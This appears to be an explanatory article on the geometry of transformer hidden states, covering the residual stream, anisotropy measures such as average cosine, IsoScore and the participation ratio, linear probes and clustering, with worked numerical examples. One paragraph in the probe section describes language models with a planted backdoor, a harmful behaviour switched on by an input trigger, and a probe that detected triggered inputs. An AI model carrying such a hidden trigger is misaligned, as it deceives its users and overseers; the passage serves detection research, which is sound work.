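# Anisotropy, clusters and low-dimensional task subspaces in transformer representations

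## Hidden states as points in a space

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, holds a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and every layer changes that list. A list of d numbers fixes a point in a space of d dimensions, so the lists that a model produces over many texts form a cloud of points. Researchers who measure the shape of this cloud have found that it usually spreads much further in some directions than in others (anisotropy), that its points gather in clusters, and that a handful of directions often vary with the task the model is doing.

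### One sentence through a transformer

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) imagine a model that follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at 44%, "the" at 33%, "your" at 15% and "that" at 8%. Picking "all", appending it to the text and running the model again gives the next word.

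Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. For the text "thanks for all the", an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025) uses 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 as an illustration. Each number selects one row of the embedding matrix, a table with d values for every vocabulary entry, and that row is the token's first vector. Some models also add a vector for the token's position at this stage, while others handle position inside the layers. The size d was 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and is 4096 in the 32-layer model behind *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). It can reach the tens of thousands in large models, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

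Each layer then makes two additions to the vector. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its feedforward part transforms the vector of each token separately. If h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of the two parts, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and after the last layer, L, the vector equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added on the way:

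h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Four tokens and 32 layers give 132 hidden states, counting the embeddings. Layers only add to the stream, so information stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Only the last token's hidden states can therefore depend on the whole input, which is why so many experiments record only that token.

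The model also normalises the vector before each part of a layer processes it, which affects the geometry. Classic layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, though many newer models skip the subtraction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the division puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d, before a learned rescaling of the coordinates. The layer's input therefore depends mostly on the hidden state's direction and little on its length.

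The model normalises the last token's final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry, and each row yields one score, or logit. In a toy model with d = 2, let the normalised state be (2, 1), the row for "fish" (3, 0) and the row for "time" (1, 1). Multiplying the state by each row entry by entry and summing gives "fish" a score of 6 and "time" a score of 3. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1, which gives probabilities of about 95% and 5%.

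Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix earlier, to the hidden states of middle layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this with GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on a prompt that asks for the capital of Poland. After layer 18, the top-scoring word was "Poland". The feedforward part of layer 19 then added one vector, and the top word became "Warsaw". They also took nonsense prompts that only repeated the name of another country and replaced the model's own feedforward outputs with such vectors. The average rank of that country's capital improved from roughly 10th to 3rd, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. Adding a fixed vector evidently helps produce the capital, but much less consistently than the Warsaw example suggests.

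Early decoding also fails on some newer models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that in 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, the unembedding matrix recovers almost nothing until the final layers. With a linear correction trained for each layer, the model's final prediction already ranked first at about 20% of positions after layer 1. This information was present in the early hidden states, but in directions that the unembedding matrix does not match.

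The architecture implies that a hidden state's contents lie along directions, which need not line up with single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that, normalisation aside, rotating the whole space and every weight matrix to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No coordinate is therefore special before training, which is why researchers in this field prefer to use directions and subspaces as their units of analysis.

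The simple sum does not describe every current model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design with several parallel streams per token, where each layer also uses a learned matrix to mix the streams' old contents. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to such designs.

### The cloud and its axes

A researcher builds a cloud by choosing a layer and which tokens to record, then running many texts through the model. These choices differ a lot between studies, and they alone can give two clouds from the same model quite different shapes. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) built one cloud per layer from words throughout a collection of sentences. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses a single vector per text, that of the last token, from a layer halfway through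 each of ten models.

The four points (6, 5), (2, 1), (5, 2) and (3, 4) are enough to illustrate the standard measurements. Their mean μ is (4, 3), and its distance from the origin, called the mean offset, is 5. Subtracting the mean from each point leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix C is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the four points h, and its rows are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much the two coordinates vary together.

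The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of C are the directions that C scales without turning, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The principal components are these eigenvectors in order of decreasing variance. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the first principal component accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the total variance.

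Subtracting the mean can change both the leading eigenvector and its share of the total. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* uses "state covariance" for the average of hhᵀ without subtracting the mean, which equals C + μμᵀ. For the four points, the leading eigenvector of this matrix accounts for 96% of the total instead of 80%, and it points almost exactly towards the mean. The larger figure therefore reflects the cloud's distance from the origin rather than its shape.

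Cosine similarity has the same weakness. It compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To compute it, we multiply the vectors entry by entry, sum the results, and divide by the product of the lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have 0, and opposite vectors have −1. Of the four points, (6, 5) and (2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, which makes them look nearly identical. Subtracting the mean turns them into (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

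*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports the principal components of hidden states for four kinds of text, including paradoxes, contradictions and underdetermined puzzles. At layer 12, the first component held 92.2% of the variance and was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the hidden state (r = 0.99995). When the researchers scaled all vectors to length 1, its share fell to 26.1%. Normalisation discards most of the length before the next layer computes anything, so we can probably learn little from this component about what the model does with the text. The four kinds of text did not form clean clusters at any depth, yet a simple classifier could tell coherent texts from incoherent ones. The directions with the most variance can therefore differ from those that contain the wanted information.

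### Subspaces, projections and rank

A linear subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by moving along a few fixed directions. In three dimensions, a line or a plane through the origin is an example. An orthonormal basis for a k-dimensional subspace consists of k vectors in it, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix U, then Uᵀh gives the k coordinates of h inside the subspace, and UUᵀh gives the projection of h, which is the point of the subspace nearest to h.

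The vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the hidden state (2, 1) has coordinate 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8). Its projection onto that line is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to the line. In three dimensions, projecting (4, 3, 7) onto the plane of the first two axes gives (4, 3, 0). Every hidden state splits in this way into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and interventions on the subspace change only the part inside.

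Rank is the number of independent directions. The vectors (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. The matrix UUᵀ always has rank k. Rank cannot exceed the sample size, so 200 hidden states span at most 200 directions, even in a 4096-dimensional space. A small sample can therefore make a cloud of hidden states look lower-dimensional than it is.

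### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates. It can be trained, for example, to distinguish hidden states from prompts that ask for a translation from those that ask for a summary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the probe's prediction as g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are the weights and offset set by training, and g converts the result into class probabilities. With weights (1, −1) and no offset, the state (5, 2) scores 3 and the state (3, 4) scores −1, and a positive score could stand for "translation". The prediction of a two-class linear probe depends only on the hidden state's position along one direction.

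The probe's accuracy is the share of labels it gets right, and only its accuracy on hidden states outside the training set counts. In 4096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4097 points unless the points are specially arranged, so a perfect score on a small training set is uninformative. Barez and colleagues also recommend the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe reaches 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success comes from its capacity to fit labels.

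High accuracy that survives these checks shows that the label is linearly decodable from the hidden state. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Researchers have disagreed more about whether a probe's success shows that the network uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a belief in earlier work that a linear probe, unlike a more complex one, reveals features the network uses. Barez and colleagues reject that inference. A hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the label, as word frequency is with part of speech.

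This does not matter for some purposes, such as raising an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. Projection onto a single direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, even though the data used to find that direction contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. That separation is enough for detection, but not for an explanation of how the model produces the behaviour.

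### Three questions

Work on hidden states thus has to answer three questions: how the cloud of states is shaped, whether a small subspace tracks the task, so that its contents change when the task or the required answer changes, and whether the model uses that subspace to produce its output. Means and eigenvalues help describe the shape, and probes help test whether a subspace tracks the task, but none of these shows whether the model uses it.

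A thermometer in a heated room shows why. Its reading rises while the heater runs and falls when the heater stops, so anyone watching it can infer with high accuracy what the heater is doing. Holding an ice cube against the thermometer lowers the reading but doesn't affect the heater. If the device were instead a thermostat that controls the heater, the daily temperature record might look the same, but the ice cube would switch the heater on.

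A subspace of the hidden states can correlate with the task whether or not the model uses it to produce its output. Later layers read the residual stream through their weight matrices. If those matrices map a direction to nearly zero, activity along that direction can track the task closely and still have almost no effect on the next token. To find out whether the model uses the subspace, a researcher has to change the activations within it and see whether the output changes. Recording more hidden states or training a better probe only gives more evidence of the correlation.

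## What anisotropy means and how to measure it

Papers on hidden states use "anisotropy" for two different properties. One is the mean offset, which gives all the vectors similar directions. The other is unequal variance across directions. A small round ball of points far from the origin has a large mean offset but equal variance in every direction. A line of points centred on the origin has no mean offset, and all its variance lies in one direction.

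Mathematically, a cloud of points is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, which means its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix. This definition doesn't depend on the cloud's mean, but the most common measurement in the literature detects whether the mean is offset from the origin.

### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh (2019) popularized the idea that hidden states crowd into a "narrow cone", using measurements of GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). Ethayarajh ran sentences from a set of text-similarity tasks through each model, sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random, and averaged the cosine similarity between them at each layer. If all directions were equally common, the average would be 0.

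The average cosine similarity between two random words was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it stayed at roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. Higher layers generally had higher averages, though BERT's second-to-last layer had a higher average than its last.

Newer models have similar averages. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report averages between 0.86 and 0.99 for six models from five families. Three of the six average 0.99, but 2 principal components cover 98% of the variance in two of them, while the third requires 3,477.

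A high average similarity between random words makes raw similarities hard to interpret. Suppose two occurrences of the same word have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0.99, those two occurrences are less alike than random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the other similarities. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the same correction, with baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

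### What average cosine measures

Let x and y be two hidden states drawn independently from the same cloud, and let u and v be the same vectors scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is u·v, the sum of the products of their coordinates. Because the draws are independent, the average of each product equals the product of the averages. Both u and v have the same average, the mean unit vector m, so

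E[cos(x, y)] = E[u·v] = E[u]·E[v] = ‖m‖²

The average cosine is thus the squared length of m, the mean of the unit-normalized vectors. It approaches 1 when the mean offset is large compared with the spread at right angles to it. The average depends only on this one global vector, so two sets of vectors with the same m have the same average cosine even if their points are arranged differently. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) describes cosine similarity as a local measure of how separable individual vectors are, which fits a single pair but not the average over random pairs.

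A small example with eight hidden states separates the two properties. The first coordinate is 7 or 13, the second and third are each +1 or −1, and every combination appears once. The second coordinate represents the task, +1 for translation and −1 for summarising. The mean is (10, 0, 0). After each state is scaled to length 1, the first coordinate is 0.980 for four of the points and 0.994 for the other four, and the other two coordinates average to zero. The mean unit vector is therefore (0.987, 0, 0), and the average cosine is 0.97.

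Subtracting the mean turns the points into (±3, ±1, ±1). Their unit vectors sum to zero, so the average cosine drops to 0. (This average includes pairing each point with itself. Without those pairs it is −1/7, but the difference disappears in a large cloud.) The shape of the cloud has not changed. The variances are still 9, 1 and 1, and the first principal component, which contains no information about the task, still holds 9/11, or 82%, of the total.

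Subtracting the mean vector from the points and subtracting the average random-pair similarity from the scores can lead to opposite conclusions about which points are more similar. The points (7, 1, 1) and (13, 1, 1) share a task and have a cosine similarity of 0.996. The points (7, 1, 1) and (7, −1, −1) have different tasks and a similarity of 0.922. Subtracting the random-pair average of 0.974 from both scores leaves the same-task pair more similar. Subtracting the mean vector from the points instead gives −0.64 for the same-task pair and +0.64 for the different-task pair, because the first coordinate, which does not indicate the task, now dominates the comparison.

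Centring data guarantees an average cosine of 0 only if the unit vectors also average to 0, as they do in a symmetric cloud. For example, the points −1, −1 and 2 on a line have mean 0, but their unit vectors −1, −1 and +1 average −1/3, so their average cosine is 1/9. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) states that centred data always have an average cosine of 0, which is therefore not quite right.

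The mean-norm ratio measures the offset more directly. It is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside average cosine. For the eight points the ratio is 10/10.11, or 0.99, and after centring it is exactly 0 for any set of vectors.

The mean-norm ratio is a fairer comparison for average cosine than the length of the mean vector, because doubling every hidden state in a layer doubles that length without changing any cosine. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether average cosine rises and falls across layers with the length of the mean vector. It did in most of the subword text models, but they found no significant correlation in GPT-2 or in the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base. They concluded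 that a shared drift does not always explain high cosines. However, the missing correlations may only reflect differences between layers in the vectors' lengths or spread.

### The partition score

Another early measure compares directions by means of exponentials. For hidden states w₁, …, w_N and a unit vector u, let

F(u) = exp(u·w₁) + … + exp(u·w_N)

When hidden states are spread evenly around the origin, F is about the same in every direction. The partition score is the smallest value of F divided by the largest, so a score near 1 should indicate isotropy. Nobody can check every direction, so researchers compute F only along the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where the rows of W are the hidden states without their mean subtracted.

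For the eight points, these eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. F is 4(e⁷ + e¹³), or about 1.8 million, along the first axis and 4(e + 1/e), or 12.3, along the second, which gives a score of 7 × 10⁻⁶. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but reversing the first one changes the score to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Centring the points raises the score to 0.15, and then doubling their coordinates lowers it to 0.019. The score therefore depends on the points' offset and scale and on an arbitrary sign, as well as on their shape.

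The exponentials produce extreme values on real models. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) obtained scores of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for BERT and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for GPT-2 in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*. Subtracting the mean raised BERT's score to 0.010 but lowered GPT-2's to 2 × 10⁻²²⁰. They also clustered GPT-2's hidden states, centred each cluster and plotted the result. The points lay along a line, which is about as anisotropic as a cloud can be, even though the average cosine between random pairs was near 0.

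### IsoScore and the participation ratio

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, built a measure from the covariance matrix alone. For a cloud in n dimensions, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the covariance matrix.
2. Multiply this list by a constant to give it length √n, the length of a list of n ones. Call the result λ̂.
3. Measure its distance from the list of ones, divided by the largest distance possible: δ = ‖λ̂ − 1‖ / √(2(n − √n)). An even cloud has δ = 0, and a line has δ = 1.
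4. Convert δ into a fraction of dimensions used: φ = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n².
5. Stretch the result to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (nφ − 1) / (n − 1).

The eight points have eigenvalues 9, 1 and 1. Step 2 turns them into 1.711, 0.190 and 0.190, and the following steps give δ = 0.847, φ = 0.486 and an IsoScore of 0.23. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the covariance matrix, so the score stays the same.

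These steps reduce to a much simpler formula. Both λ̂ and the list of ones have squared length n, so

‖λ̂ − 1‖² = 2n − 2(λ̂₁ + … + λ̂ₙ)

Dividing by 2(n − √n) gives δ², and hence δ²(n − √n) = n − (λ̂₁ + … + λ̂ₙ). The bracket in step 4 is therefore just the sum of the λ̂ values. By step 2, this sum equals √n · (λ₁ + … + λₙ) / √(λ₁² + … + λₙ²), or √(n · PR), where

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

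This is the participation ratio. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are 0, it is k, so it counts the directions that share the variance. Step 4 becomes φ = PR/n, and step 5 becomes

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1)

For the eight points, PR is 11²/(81 + 1 + 1) = 1.46, and (1.46 − 1)/2 is again 0.23. IsoScore contains the same information as the participation ratio, rescaled to allow comparison between spaces of different dimension. Because a participation ratio cannot be below 1, this relationship also clears up a claim by Rudman and colleagues that GPT and GPT-2 embeddings do not use even one dimension evenly.

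Rudman and colleagues compared IsoScore with four older measures in six tests on artificial point clouds, and IsoScore passed all six. The older measures were average cosine, the partition score, the intrinsic dimension score and variance explained. The intrinsic dimension score estimates the cloud's dimension from distances between neighbouring points and divides it by n. Variance explained is the share of variance in the first k principal components divided by k/n.

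| Test | Change to the cloud | Older measures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Moves an even 10-dimensional cloud away from the origin | Average cosine, partition score |
| Scale | Raises all variances together, from 1 to 25, with a fixed mean | Average cosine, partition score |
| Largest variance | Raises one variance out of ten from 1 to 75 | Average cosine, intrinsic dimension, variance explained |
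| Rotation | Turns a stretched two-dimensional cloud | Partition score |
| Dimensions used | Spreads equal variance over 1 to 25 of 25 dimensions | All four |
| Mixture | Adds points from a round ball to 1,000 points on a line | Average cosine, variance explained |

All six criteria follow from defining isotropy through the covariance matrix, so a measure built on that definition has an advantage. The tests show which measures match the definition, not which are useful. The participation ratio was not tested, but it would do equally well because IsoScore is only a rescaled version of it. Rudman and colleagues also write that the partition score is close to 1 for any centred data. This held for their even, artificial point clouds, but Rajaee and Pilehvar's centred BERT vectors scored 0.010.

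IsoScore was below 0.18 throughout GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). In a 768-dimensional space, 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 139, so representations with a low score can still use many directions. Rudman and colleagues found no significant decline in IsoScore from early to late layers. The rise in cosine similarity that Ethayarajh saw towards GPT-2's last layer is therefore better read as a growing offset relative to the spread than as variance collapsing into fewer directions.

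### How large cosines are by chance

To judge whether two hidden states are unusually similar, we can compare their cosine similarity with that of two random unit vectors in n dimensions, with every direction equally likely. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/n. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√n, and its distribution is close to normal. The standard deviation is 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096, where only about one random pair in 700 has a cosine beyond ±0.05.

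Real clouds are uneven, so larger cosines are common. For a centred cloud, the average of (x·y)² over independent pairs is λ₁² + … + λₙ², and the average squared length of a vector is λ₁ + … + λₙ. If all the vectors have the same length, the average squared cosine is exactly 1/PR. A typical cosine between unrelated vectors is therefore about 1/√PR in size, rather than the 1/√n of an even cloud. With a participation ratio of 25, unrelated vectors often have cosines around ±0.2, even in 4,096 dimensions, where 0.2 would be almost 13 standard deviations from 0 for an even cloud.

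The average cosine between random pairs therefore reflects the offset, and after centring, the spread of the cosines reflects unequal variance. For the eight centred points, the average cosine is 0 and the average squared cosine is 0.69, which is 1/1.46.

The average cosine converges quickly as the number of pairs grows. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Rudman and colleagues found much lower average cosines than earlier studies had, and they suspected sampling noise because they used 250,000 pairs and the earlier studies used as few as 1,000. An error of 0.03 is too small to explain a large gap, and differences in the texts, the tokens or the processing of the vectors seem more likely causes.

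### Small samples and noisy points

The participation ratio needs far more data. With m centred vectors of equal length, the participation ratio of the sample is 1 divided by the average squared cosine over all m² ordered pairs. These include each vector paired with itself, which always has a cosine of 1. The m self-pairs add 1/m to the average, and the other pairs contribute about 1/PR, so

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/PR + 1/m

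For a perfectly even cloud, PR = n, so the sample value is about nm/(n + m). With 500 points in 4,096 dimensions, this is 446 instead of 4,096, and the IsoScore is 0.11 instead of 1. Getting within 10% of the true value for an even cloud takes nine times as many points as dimensions, or nearly 37,000 here. The bias is much smaller if the variance is concentrated. With a true participation ratio of 25, the same 500 points give about 24.

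Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general version of this law, with an extra term for recordings that include only some of the neurons. In a language model we can read every coordinate, so only the number of texts matters. They correct the estimate by leaving the self-pairs out of the sums. Centring complicates this because the sample mean includes every point. The full formula averages over sets of up to four different points.

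They tried the method on 4,096-dimensional hidden states from Llama 3, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the ordinary estimate of dimensionality fell while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Comparing layers with equal sample sizes may therefore work even when the estimates themselves are wrong.

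Noise pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers clouds in which each point is a token's average hidden state over a limited number of contexts. The errors in these averages add roughly equal variance in all directions. Suppose the true cloud has variance 1 in 10 of 1,000 directions and none elsewhere. Adding a noise variance of 0.01 in every direction raises the participation ratio from 10 to 39. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately and compute the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two sets are independent, so they contribute nothing to this covariance on average.

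IsoScore*, which Rudman and Eickhoff introduced, deals with small samples by borrowing information. It starts from the covariance matrix Σ(X) of the small sample and the covariance matrix Σ(S) of a large separate sample from the same source. It mixes them as

Σ(ζ) = (1 − ζ)Σ(X) + ζΣ(S)

where ζ is between 0 and 1, and then carries out the IsoScore steps on the eigenvalues of the mixture. At ζ = 0 the result is ordinary IsoScore. (One passage in the paper swaps the two weights, but its algorithm and its proof use this version.)

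If the large sample is accurate, mixing shrinks the bias term from 1/m to about (1 − ζ)²/m. Rudman and Eickhoff tested the method on a 768-dimensional artificial cloud with a true score of 0.86. By the formulas above, 700 points should give an ordinary IsoScore of about 0.44, and ζ = 0.8 should raise it to about 0.84. The improvement depends on Σ(S), because a large sample from different texts or another layer would shift the score towards that of the wrong cloud.

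Rudman and Eickhoff used IsoScore* to test a popular training penalty that pushes average cosine towards 0. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT with this penalty. It lowered the average cosine and shifted the mean of the hidden states, mostly in one coordinate, but it did not even out the variance. The last layers still scored only between 0.004 and 0.007 on IsoScore*.

### When rank-based similarity beats cosine

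The eight centred points showed how one coordinate with a large variance can dominate cosine similarity. Rank-based similarity limits this effect by replacing each coordinate with its rank within its own vector and then correlating the two lists of ranks. For example, (100, 3, 1, 2) has nearly equal cosine similarities with (90, 3, 1, 2) and (100, 1, 3, 2), at 1.0000 and 0.9996. The corresponding rank correlations are 1 and 0.2, because the huge first coordinate counts only as the largest of four.

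Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when this helps by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 sentence-embedding models, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. Parupudi scored each measure by the rank correlation between its similarities and the labels, and split the models by the share of total variance in their single most variable coordinate. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, the best alternative to cosine raised the correlation by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, the best alternative raised it by 0.055, from a cosine baseline of 0.324, and rank-based similarity alone raised it by 0.053. Measures that add up absolute differences between coordinates also beat cosine in these nine models.

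The share of variance in the top coordinate had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain. Without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, the correlation was 0.91. The correlation was 0.69 for average cosine and about 0.55 for both IsoScore and the participation ratio. The last two agree because one is a rescaled version of the other.

The models in this study also show that a larger offset does not always come with more unequal variance. The embedding model multilingual-E5-large has an average cosine of 0.71 and an IsoScore of 0.116, while Mistral-7B, a general language model, has an average cosine of 0.47 and an IsoScore of only 0.004. Multilingual-E5-large is therefore the more anisotropic of the two by average cosine, but its variance is spread far more evenly. It belongs to the group in which changing the similarity measure brought almost no benefit.

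Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal directions from each model's vectors. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, cosine's performance rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by about 10%. This is good evidence that the leading directions are responsible, but Parupudi notes that removing them also removes everything else they contain. That can include part of the mean offset. In the other ten models, the same removal made cosine slightly worse, so their leading directions held useful information.

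Rank-based similarity depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the whole space changes it but leaves every cosine the same. The method works here because these trained models concentrate variance in individual coordinates. It could fail on a set of vectors whose dominant direction is spread over many coordinates.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the question, but the partition score is hard to recommend for any question because it mixes offset, scale and shape. None of these measures can identify the task coordinate. In the eight-point example, that coordinate holds 9% of the variance, the same share as the irrelevant third coordinate.

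| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do the vectors share a common direction? | Average cosine of random pairs, or the mean-norm ratio | Neither describes the shape of the cloud |
| How many directions share the variance? | Participation ratio | Few points lower it, and noise raises it |
| How evenly does the cloud fill its space, compared with a cloud in another space? | IsoScore | It has the same biases as the participation ratio |
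| How even is a cloud known only from a small batch? | IsoScore* | It needs a large sample from the same source |
| Are two particular vectors unusually similar? | Their cosine, compared with those of random pairs from the same layer | 1/√n understates how much random cosines vary |
| Could a single coordinate distort cosine similarity? | Largest share of variance in one coordinate | It depends on the choice of axes |

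## Clusters and their shapes

A single stretched cloud of points and several separate groups can have the same covariance matrix. For example, points spread evenly along a line and points in two tight clumps at its ends both have all their variance in one direction. If we can group the hidden states by a known label, such as the task or language of their text, we can split the covariance matrix into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to the spread within them.

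### Spread between and within clusters

Suppose a cloud with mean μ has K clusters, and cluster k has centre μₖ and contains a share pₖ of the points. The deviation of a point h in cluster k from the overall mean is the sum of two steps:

h − μ = (μₖ − μ) + (h − μₖ)

The second step averages to zero within each cluster, so the products of the two steps cancel when we average over the cloud. This leaves

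C = B + W

where B is the sum of pₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ over the clusters, and W is the sum of pₖCₖ, with Cₖ the covariance matrix of cluster k around its own centre. B is the between-cluster covariance and W the within-cluster covariance.

The K centres span at most K − 1 dimensions around the mean. Their weighted deviations pₖ(μₖ − μ) sum to zero, so any K − 1 of them determine the last. The centres of two tasks lie on a line, and those of ten languages span at most nine dimensions, even when the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions.

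In the previous section's eight-point example, the second coordinate gives the task. Grouping the points by task puts that coordinate's variance of 1 into B and leaves the other coordinates' variances of 9 and 1 in W.

The silhouette score measures how compact and how well separated a set of groups is. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

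silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. It approaches 1 for tight, distant groups, is near 0 for overlapping ones, and is negative for points that lie closer to another group than to their own. If one group consists of the points 0 and 1 on a line and another of 10 and 11, the point 0 has a = 1 and b = 10.5, so its silhouette is 0.90.

Groups can have a low silhouette and still be easy to tell apart. With many hidden states at each of the eight positions, grouping them by task gives a silhouette of only 0.19, although the second coordinate separates the tasks perfectly. Grouping them by the first coordinate, which is irrelevant to the task, gives 0.73.

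### Do clusters rule out isotropy?

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a cloud cannot both contain well-defined clusters and be isotropic. They compare what it takes to raise the silhouette with what it takes to raise IsoScore. A high silhouette requires large distances between points with different labels and small distances between points with the same label. IsoScore rises with the cosine between the list of variances and a list of ones, which is

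(λ₁ + … + λₙ) / (√n · √(λ₁² + … + λₙ²))

The sum in the numerator is the total variance, which is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points. Mickus and colleagues infer that isotropy requires every pairwise distance to be large, including distances within a cluster. The two goals would then conflict unless every point has its own label.

They extend the argument to linear classifiers. If c is the weight vector of a class, the score of a hidden state h for that class is

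h·c = ½(‖h‖² + ‖c‖² − ‖h − c‖²)

The only ways to raise this score are to lengthen the vectors or move h closer to c. At the optimum, all points of a class coincide. Training a classifier should therefore produce clusters and, by the first argument, anisotropy.

Mickus and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In each, they trained the embeddings directly as parameters, together with a linear classifier, for 1,000 steps and averaged the results over five random starts. Silhouette scores rose and IsoScores fell in all four experiments.

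| Task | Embeddings | Items | Correlation of silhouette and IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | Sentences | 10,662 | −0.808 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Pairs of sentences | 9,842 | −0.878 |
| Part of speech | Words | 11,462 | −0.947 |
| Broad category of meaning | Words | 2,275 | −0.978 |

In further runs with three sentence-embedding models on eight standard language tasks, Mickus and colleagues found correlations of −0.84 to −0.94 between clustering and isotropy. But these correlations compare successive steps of the same training run, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will correlate strongly. The correlations confirm that the clouds became more clustered and less isotropic, but they don't show that one change requires the other.

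Mickus and colleagues ignore the denominator of the cosine in their mathematical argument, a gap they partly concede. The numerator alone measures size rather than shape. Doubling every coordinate multiplies it by four but leaves IsoScore unchanged.

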